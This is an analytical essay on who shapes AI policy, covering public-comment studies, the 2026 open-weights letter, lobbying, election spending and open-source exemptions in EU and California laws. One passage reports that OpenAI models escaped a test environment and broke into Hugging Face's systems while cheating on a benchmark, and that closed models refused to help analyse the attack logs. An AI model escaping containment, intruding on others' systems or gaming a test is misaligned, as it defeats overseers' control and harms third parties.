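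Carvão and colleagues looked more closely at disagreements within industry. They read 45 submissions themselves, most of them from companies, investors and trade associations. They also had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, give every comment in the collection a primary and a secondary label from a list of six "worldviews", which included "safety advocate" and "open AI innovator". They checked Gemini's labels against those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the worldview labels matched about 85% of the time.

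They found that technology companies generally wanted American leadership and little regulation, but differed in emphasis. Traditional suppliers of business technology often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI, concerned with fairness and accountability. Frontier labs, internet platforms and venture capitalists were more often "accelerationists", who want fast development and see regulation as an obstacle. Safety advocacy was largely absent from the industry submissions, though Anthropic was a notable exception.

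Carvão and colleagues' comparisons with "civil society" are less useful because of how they grouped commenters. They put non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo in that category and, in their final analysis, added trade associations, so the US Chamber of Commerce counted as civil society alongside the Electronic Frontier Foundation. None of the 45 submissions they read themselves came from a volunteer software project, though the list included Meta and the AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI.

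Officials who receive thousands of comments may not read them all themselves. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that 83% of respondents to a more recent Canadian consultation were individuals, and that the government department in charge used language models, with human oversight, to find and summarise common themes. At least seven US federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Summaries can easily omit unusual details, such as a maintainer's explanation of why her program has no user accounts, so how officials summarise comments may matter as much as who sends them.

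### Whose concerns ended up in the plan?

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the submissions with the plan the White House published in July 2025. It used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and counted how often different types of commenters used particular terms. Individuals wrote mostly about what AI would do to people's lives, while other commenters were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's interest in security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

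This is good evidence of whose concerns the plan resembles, but weaker evidence that the comments influenced it. The executive order that commissioned the plan had already made American "dominance" in AI the goal. An administration with that goal would probably have written about security and development even if no company had commented. Topic modelling also identifies a document's subjects better than its positions. A document that discusses regulation at length might be for or against it.

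*AI in every home*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, compares the plan with comments from some 755 organisations and supports the same general picture. The White House took up several popular requests, such as AI education and investment in data centres and the power grid. It also supported open-source and open-weight research. The plan left out three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI.

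The plan's most telling omission is copyright, which nearly all of the individual commenters had written about. Their comments, from more than 9,000 people, had no visible effect. In his speech launching the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement shouldn't be so strict that it holds back innovation. But the plan gave high priority to fighting "woke AI", which only a few organisations had brought up.

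Open-source developers did better than safety advocates. The plan backed open models. It also included some research on how AI systems work and how to control them, and more evaluation, which safety advocates wanted, but it set no general limits on dangerous uses. The administration's own preferences explain this at least as well as the comments do, since the organisations disagreed about how much to regulate. The plan was also only advisory, although the three executive orders Trump signed alongside it, including one on "woke AI", did bind federal agencies.

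### Do companies win by supplying the evidence?

One worry about public comments is that companies will use their technical knowledge to shape what officials believe. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called a version of this "information capture" in 2010. Participants with ample resources can submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage and the rules come to favor them, even if nobody has done anything improper.

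Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal consultations on AI. These were proposed rules and requests for information to which the government had published some response, such as a report or guidance. The consultations drew 13,698 comments, of which the researchers analysed 2,664.

The researchers removed most of the others, 10,452 comments, because they were under two pages long and earlier work had found that such short comments were unlikely to contain much substance. At least 8,327 of these came from individuals. The researchers also dropped unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-identical letters from organised campaigns. In two of those letters, an artist and the owner of a small animation business made the same complaint about AI companies in almost the same words.

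These exclusions make sense in a study of citations, since a paragraph typed into a web form rarely has any. But they leave businesses as the largest group, with 709 comments, although individuals originally sent far more. The study would have excluded a volunteer's half-page explanation of why she cannot monitor her users, but kept a trade association's forty-page submission. It therefore describes the evidence in long comments, and can't be used to judge whether officials paid attention to short ones.

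Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. Universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

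Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest this is because companies describe their own experience and leave the legal arguments to their associations. Open-source volunteers rarely have an association to make legal arguments for them.

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. These 38 were 13 civil-society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so heavy self-citation was not limited to companies.

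Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They suggest that civil-society groups often act as "honest brokers", experts who widen a decision-maker's range of options, while businesses act as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular option.

Counting citations is a questionable test of either idea. Wagner was concerned about technical information that others can't match, and a company's most valuable information may have no citation at all. If a frontier lab tells an agency that its internal tests found no danger, the agency has little to check the claim against, whereas officials can look up the published papers that a university cites. Fewer citations from companies might therefore mean that they rely on their authority, which is not reassuring. A long list of references doesn't make a group an honest broker either,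 since it could have chosen only papers that support its own side.

Spangher and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. In their much larger collection, which covers federal rules on every subject, 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority. Agencies have to address both subjects when they make a rule. Individuals' comments were spread over many concerns. Spangher and colleagues say this confirms Wagner's theory. It does show that companies write about subjects that agencies must address, but companies would presumably write about costs anyway, because they have to pay them.

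Neither study measures capture itself, which would require knowing what the rules would have been without the companies' comments. Tran and colleagues say they could not test influence, because many of the AI consultations had not led to any regulation. They also point out that AI companies have other advantages over most commenters, such as lobbying, media access and congressional testimony, so a company might not need to put much effort into a public comment.

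### How often do comments change binding rules?

Researchers have more evidence about binding rules on other subjects, because agencies publish a proposal first and a final text later. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies. They report that when agencies rewrite provisions, they adopt commenters' wording between 11% and 26% of the time. That range covers only rewritten provisions, so it doesn't show what share of all comments ends up in the law.

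The researchers used language models to divide rules into provisions and comments into claims, and to match claims with provisions on the same point. They then sampled 1,000 matched pairs. In 800, the agency had modified a provision, and in the other 200 it had added a new one. They used a language model to judge whether the final text contained wording from the comment that wasn't in the proposal. They found such wording in 10.8% of the pairs with modified provisions and 26% of those with new ones. In a further 11.8% and 32%, respectively, the agency had addressed the commenter's concern in its own words.

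The sample excludes comments about provisions that agencies left unchanged or dropped. In the rules that the researchers could follow from proposal to final text, agencies left about half of the proposed provisions unchanged, dropped 43% and modified only 8%. Persuading an agency to drop a provision would be a clear success for a commenter, so the measure could miss some of the most effective comments as well as many ineffective ones.

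Shared wording also doesn't mean that commenters got what they wanted. In one of the researchers' strongest examples, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed to restrict some airspace. A commenter pointed out that the restriction would apply on fewer than 36 days a year and argued that a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable. The final rule kept the restricted area but limited its use to 36 days a year. The commenter probably got a better rule, but not the temporary restriction they had asked for.

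Researchers could link only about 18% of comments to an agency response. Agencies agreed with 25% of these comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Many of the rest received only an acknowledgement.

Studies have reached different conclusions about who gets the changes they ask for. Tran and colleagues recount that early studies found little evidence that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Later research by Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors, who had more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, is among the best-known of these papers. More recent studies that use computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak associations at best.

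Part of the advantage may come from what businesses write. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Mass campaigns seem to have little measurable effect. A safety group that wants to change a binding rule would probably do better to propose a specific test and show that it works than to collect 10,000 signatures. An open-source project might do well to explain exactly which duty it can't carry out and suggest different wording.

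A comment can be cited in a final rule without having changed it. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 for *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026). According to Tran and colleagues' summary, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect themselves in court, where they may have to show that they considered the objections. A company cited often in a final rule may therefore have been the one most likely to sue.

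## Who speaks for each group, and who pays?

Neither safety advocates nor open-source developers have a membership list or elected leaders. Anyone can claim to speak for them, and the organisations that get heard tend to have money. Some of that money comes from companies whose products AI rules would affect.

### The July 2026 open letter

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the debate to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta responded with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

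The signatories argued that open-weight models let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models, and that they keep customers from depending on a single provider. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique that officials shouldn't confuse with theft.

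They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", partly because modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that closed models can also fail or be breached. An incident that month supported their case. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to help analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines.

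This argument works best for cybersecurity. The letter does not discuss biological weapons, where defenders may gain little from having the same model as the attacker. The signatories also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is an awkward standard for a release nobody can reverse, because thousands of people may have copies by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

The original PDF, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories. Xinhua counted 32 within a day, and an updated copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), puts the total at more than 270 by 3 August.

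OpenAI and Google are in Microsoft's copy of the letter but not in the original, so neither was a founding signatory. OpenAI seems to have signed first. Xinhua had already named it as a signatory, and TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* found its name on the list while Google's was still missing. Axios reported that both had signed by the end of the weekend of 25–26 July.

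The table gives examples of who signed and what they might gain from open weights.

| Type of signatory | Examples | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More models in use means more demand for chips |
| Cloud firms | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Customers rent computers to run the models |
| Developers of open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs | They can keep releasing their models |
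| Developers of mostly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Less obvious, though both have also released open-weight models |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Y Combinator | Start-ups they fund can build on cheap models |
| Businesses that use AI | Uber, DoorDash, Spotify | Lower prices and a choice of supplier |
| Nonprofits | EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | Openness is part of their mission |

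Signing the letter did not always mean agreeing with all of it. Capital Brief quoted Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying that parts of it "need further definition over time".

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

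Amodei read the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he objected to both claims. The signatories were slightly more cautious, writing that openness "may be" an important path to safety. But his counterexample is serious. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even if all went well.

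He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first would reduce sales at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promoted the letter, so both men were defending positions that suited their companies.

The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the US government had restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off worldwide because it had no practical way to apply a nationality rule. It complained that the restriction was disproportionate because other companies' models had the same capability. The letter's signatories could make much the same argument against restricting open models. The comparison is reasonable, but Anthropic was able to switch off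 its models, which would have been impossible if their weights had been published.

Anthropic was less isolated among AI workers than among AI companies. On 28 July it joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in petitioning the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. The employers' signatures on the open-weights letter are therefore weak evidence of what their staff think of the risks.

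### Do the companies speak for volunteers?

Volunteers and companies share an interest in the letter's main request. A ban on publishing weights would stop hobbyists as well as Meta, and people who build on published models would have fewer to choose from. EleutherAI's signature suggests that at least some noncommercial developers thought the letter served them.

The companies have less reason to care about how rules would affect small projects. They did not ask for lighter duties for unpaid developers, or for Slater's principle that duties should depend on knowledge and control. The letter is mainly about weights, so it does little for developers who want companies to publish their training code and data too.

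No company promised to publish more, either. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models* notes that most big developers keep the weights of their best models hidden. OpenAI and Google could sign without changing that practice.

Nonprofits also represent open-source volunteers imperfectly. The Linux Foundation, for example, gets much of its money from corporate members. That money supports software that volunteers rely on, but it gives the foundation a reason to avoid conflict with those companies.

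Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, wrote his own reply to Amodei. He agreed with the signatories that open models aren't the main danger. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab, and worries more about someone leaking a closed model than about planned releases, which usually come after testing and after similar models have been available for a while. He also complained that open-source maintainers outside the labs' security programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find.

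But Sanfilippo also believes that AI could cause human extinction. He wants an international safety organisation, recognised by governments, because he thinks no company should decide alone whether its model is safe enough. The letter contains no such proposal, although the company Redis signed it. He also thinks AI executives shouldn't get to represent everyone else "just because they have GPUs and money". One programmer can't speak for all volunteers either, but his post shows that someone can defend open models and also want strong safety institutions.

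### Who funds safety advocates?

Many safety organisations depend on a few wealthy donors. The best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Politico reported in 2024 that he had given it cryptocurrency worth about $660 million.

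In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Critics told Bordelon that the programme could lead officials to focus on speculative catastrophes over present problems such as bias, and to support rules that favoured leading AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it does not direct its fellows' work or promote particular policies.

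AI companies used a similar channel. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Congress has few technical experts of its own, so lawmakers have good reason to accept both kinds of fellow. The arrangement still deserves scrutiny, because a fellow can help draft a bill while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. A list of placements shows that fellows had access, but showing influence would require knowing what they wrote and whether legislators would have acted differently without them.

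Some safety campaigns take money directly from an AI company. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and stronger oversight. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) described Anthropic as its only disclosed donor at the time. Public First Action can reasonably say that the rules it wants would also apply to Anthropic. But a group with such a donor is unlikely to campaign for the worldwide halt to frontier AI development that MIRI wants.

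### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask who was funding its critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had since started a competing company, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure from a nonprofit into a more conventional business. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised the plan. In October, NBC News counted at least seven, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

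Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was sponsoring California's AI safety bill at the time, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate its critics. He said Musk had not funded Encode. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

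Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode or other critics who had appeared after he sued. He also said that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had chosen to take part in the case. Musk had also been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill, or a list of the journalists who had talked to The Midas Project. Even a subpoena sent for good reasons takes up a small organisation's time and leaves it with legal fees that OpenAI could afford far more easily.

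### Do safety rules protect large companies?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that serve itself instead of the public. He argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the regulations originated with the large companies.

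Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with lower revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn added that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

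The restaurant comparison is only partly reassuring, since very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Exemptions are a better answer and should protect nearly all volunteers, but they don't help a company that wants to publish a model near the frontier. Amodei's tests would apply to open and closed models alike, but a careful tester would have to assume that people will strip the safeguards from an open model. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its safeguards stay in place.

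Such a rule could therefore benefit Anthropic. It could also be justified if the open model would help someone make a biological weapon. Knowing who profits from a rule is a reason to check the evidence for it, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

Safety advocates also point out that some of the largest AI interests oppose them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a campaign for lighter regulation, which would be strange if safety rules mainly protected companies like his. Sacks could answer that his complaint is about Anthropic, which may find strict rules easier to meet because it already does much of what they require. That complaint doesn't apply to MIRI, whose proposals would stop Anthropic from developing new frontier models.

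Open-source developers face a similar accusation. Companies can also gain from the absence of a rule, and Nvidia profits when more people run more models. Andreessen Horowitz, which fought California's SB 1047, invests in companies that would have to comply with such laws. These interests don't make the arguments for openness wrong, but volunteer developers can expect the companies to settle for a deal that protects corporate releases and leaves smaller projects unprotected.

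### Lobbying

AI lobbying has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

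Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, in which a government watchdog's news division analyzed disclosures, put OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined in the same quarter, up 23% from the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. CNBC's figures, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), total only $4.4 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. The two analyses probably count different things, so combining them into one trend would be a mistake.

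Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI or Nvidia in the second quarter, according to CNBC's figures, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the subjects it lobbied on. Lobbying reports name subjects and bills but don't have to state which side a company took, so totals for "the AI industry" may combine spending by companies that lobbied against one another.

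### The 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future campaigned for fast AI development and lighter regulation. Former members of Congress from both parties responded by setting up the Public First network, which supported candidates who wanted more oversight.

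The table compares the two networks' money. The sums come from federal filings, a tracker based on those filings by the newsletter Citation Needed, and the networks' announcements as reported by Axios, including in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in February 2026; Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave $20 million |
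| Total the network announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | Nearly $50 million by February 2026, with a goal of $75 million |
| Amount visible in filings | $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent by about October 2026 | $3.9 million raised by one of its three super PACs in the first half of 2026 |
| Affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |

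The filings show that a handful of donors can fund a campaign. Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $25.2 million in the first quarter, almost exactly what Andreessen and Horowitz gave that February. But filings don't show all of a network's funding. The Leading the Future network announced about $59 million more than the tracker found, perhaps because some of the money was only pledged or had gone to Build American AI. Public First's (2026) filing covers only a small part of its network's resources.

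The two sides fought most openly over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him, while Public First and other pro-safety groups spent $19 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had no major AI backer and promised not to let either side direct him.

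The safety side outspent its opponents by more than two to one and lost. Leading the Future's advertisements may not have decided the race, since Lasher might have won anyway. But legislators elsewhere will have noticed that sponsoring an AI safety law can attract an $8 million campaign. If that deters some of them from sponsoring one, the spending will have had an effect that doesn't appear in election results.

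Win rates are an even poorer guide. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come, and that Public First Action's candidates had won every race except Bores's. Both groups could get these results by backing likely winners. Donations to likely winners may buy goodwill with future members of Congress, but they don't decide who gets elected.

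The November results were worse for the industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together and found that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The $250 million is combined AI and cryptocurrency spending, and Leading the Future spent far less. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost.

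Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Public First therefore claimed too much when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger about data centres helped shape key races, but voters who dislike a data centre near their homes haven't necessarily taken a side on frontier safety tests or open weights.

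### The fight over state AI laws

Much of this money went into the dispute over whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. Leading the Future wanted a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS described as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

The case for a single national law is reasonable, because someone who publishes a model online publishes it in every state at once, and a volunteer can't hire lawyers to study fifty sets of rules. Safety advocates object that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so barring state laws now would leave companies with almost no binding rules. Both sides could in principle accept a national law with strong safeguards and exemptions for small projects, but each suspects that the other would deliver only one of the two.

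In 2025 Congress twice rejected attempts to limit state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year ban, which Encode and 76 other groups opposed, from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that winter with the annual defence bill, but opposition in both parties stopped them. The industry had far more money than the safety groups, but the safety groups had allies that money couldn't easily replace, including child-safety campaigners and Republican governors who wanted to keep their states' powers.

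Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after the Senate vote, so its spending was partly a response to that loss. Comparing budgets with results can mislead, partly because a group may spend the most where it is weakest.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This gave the industry part of what Congress had refused. Lobbying reports can't show how much the industry's spending contributed, because Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, already wanted to override state laws.

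## What happens when a law is drafted without open-source developers?

Successive drafts of a law are better evidence of who shaped it than spending totals, and several sets of drafts exist for laws that affect open-source developers. Since 2022, lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento have written rules that many open-source projects could not have followed, and then revised them.

### How to tell who changed a law

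The first step in judging whether a campaign changed a law is to compare the drafts. If a clause reads the same before and after the campaign, the campaign didn't change it, although it may have stopped lawmakers from making it worse. A letter sent in June can't have caused an amendment made in May. A group that proposed specific wording and got it has a stronger claim to have influenced the law than one that asked lawmakers to be careful. But if a large trade association asked for the same change, a volunteer group's letter may have made no difference.

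These checks are useful for ruling out weak claims of influence, but they can't prove influence, since a legislator may act on an unrecorded phone call. They also need a published draft, which the NTIA's consultation on open weights did not provide.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a law on the security of software and connected devices, not an AI law. Manufacturers must assess their products' security risks, fix vulnerabilities for years after a sale, and apply the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

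Mike Milinkovich runs the Eclipse Foundation, a large open-source organisation based in Europe. In an interview for heise Developer's *Open Source* (2023), he recalled that the Commission's president had spoken in 2021 about making connected devices more secure. The draft that the Commission published in September 2022 covered all software. He thought this had surprised the rest of the industry as well.

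The Commission's draft exempted free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a "commercial activity", but it described commercial activity very broadly. Selling a program counted, but so could charging for technical support or giving a program away as a platform for other paid services. A maintainer who published a free program and charged a few users for help might therefore have had the same duties as a manufacturer.

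In April 2023 about a dozen open-source organisations signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They called their community "underrepresented" in the development of the Act. They wrote that open-source code made up more than 70% of the software in Europe's digital products, yet they had no "established relationship" with the two bodies that negotiate EU laws: the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet. The signatories asked to be consulted during the rest of the process and to have a permanent channel for dialogue afterwards.

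Milinkovich partly blamed open-source organisations themselves. He told heise that they had historically done "a poor job of explaining" their work to policymakers and should have started years earlier.

The final text of 2024 treats open source quite differently.

| | Commission's draft (2022) | Final text (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Charging for technical support | A possible sign of commercial activity | Not commercial if the charge only recovers actual costs |
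| Accepting donations | Not addressed | Not commercial if there is no intention to make a profit |
| Contributing code to someone else's project | Not addressed | Outside the Act |
| Foundations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use | No category of their own | "Open-source software stewards", with lighter duties and no fines |

A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report some exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. It doesn't have to certify the software, but a company that sells a product containing the software must certify that product.

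The signatories' letter is an unlikely source for the wording of these changes, because it proposed none. The changes did go in the direction the signatories wanted, and the final text came after the letter. By October 2023 there were three versions of the Act. Milinkovich thought open source would be "mostly okay" under the Council's version, but he expected many providers to forbid the use of their code in Europe under the other two. National governments were therefore already close to the signatories' position before the final negotiations, which were held in private.

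Open-source groups may well have persuaded those governments. Milinkovich said that no official delegation had met the Commission, but that there had been many formal and informal discussions. Aertsen, in *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*, credits "active engagement" by many independent voices. He is well informed but not neutral, since he works at NLnet Labs, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for the internet's infrastructure. NLnet Labs followed the Act from the start. Manufacturers also had a strong reason to want the change, because their products depend on open-source code. Developers probably explained the problem, and the economy's dependence on their work probably gave legislators a reason to listen.

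### California's age-signal law

From January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 (AB 1043) requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device, and to tell apps which age bracket the user belongs to. The Act, which isn't an AI law, defines a provider as "a person or entity that develops, licenses, or controls the operating system software".

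Apple fits that definition easily, but many volunteer-run versions of Linux do not. Slater adds that the Act appeared to cover people who had only contributed code to an operating system or app. The penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

Google and Meta supported the bill, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*, and it passed with large majorities from both parties. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted in March, five months after the bill became law, that the technology press had only recently begun to ask what the Act meant by an "operating system".

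Assembly member Buffy Wicks, the Act's author, introduced a bill to amend it, AB 1856, in February 2026. CyberInsider (2026) reported that she did so after hearing concerns from Linux developers and the EFF. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), a staff analysis from April, traces the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had asked for changes on behalf of streaming services and video-game developers, whose customers often share an account across several devices. The analysis does not discuss open source, and it lists no open-source organisation among the bill's supporters or opponents. The April version exempted operating systems that have no account setup, which would have helped some Linux projects, but the analysis doesn't identify who asked for the exemption.

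In May, legislators added an explicit exemption. The new definition of an operating-system provider excludes entities that distribute an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Legislators also clarified that the Act covers complete apps and operating systems, not the components inside them.

Developers and users can reasonably claim credit for this change. The exemption came soon after their complaints, and EFF attributed it to "public outrage". The groups on record in April had not asked for a clause about open licences. Film studios wanted streaming services to be able to rely on their own customer data, and TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to extending the Act to websites. Open-source developers seem to have had influence here without much formal presence, because their users complained loudly enough.

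Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reports that both chambers approved AB 1856 in late August without a dissenting vote, which left the decision to the governor. The EFF welcomed the exemption but opposed the rest of the bill. In May it warned that browsers and websites would also have to request users' ages, so Linux users who are not asked their age at setup might still be asked online.

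### Licences that nobody can revoke

California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as SB 942, deals with deepfakes. It requires developers of AI systems that make images, video or audio to embed in the output a hidden label that identifies the system and its developer. If they license the system, the licensee must keep the labelling. Legislators then had to decide what a developer should do about a licensee who removes it. The table quotes the original Act, as reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, and two versions of a later bill, SB 1000, from CalMatters (2026).

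| Version | What a developer must do after learning that a licensee has broken the rules |
|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | "revoke the license within 96 hours" |
| SB 1000 as of June 2026 | "terminate the licensee's authorization to use the GenAI system within 72 hours" |
| SB 1000 as enacted in September 2026 | Within 72 hours, either terminate the authorisation or notify the licensee of the breach and the reporting rules |

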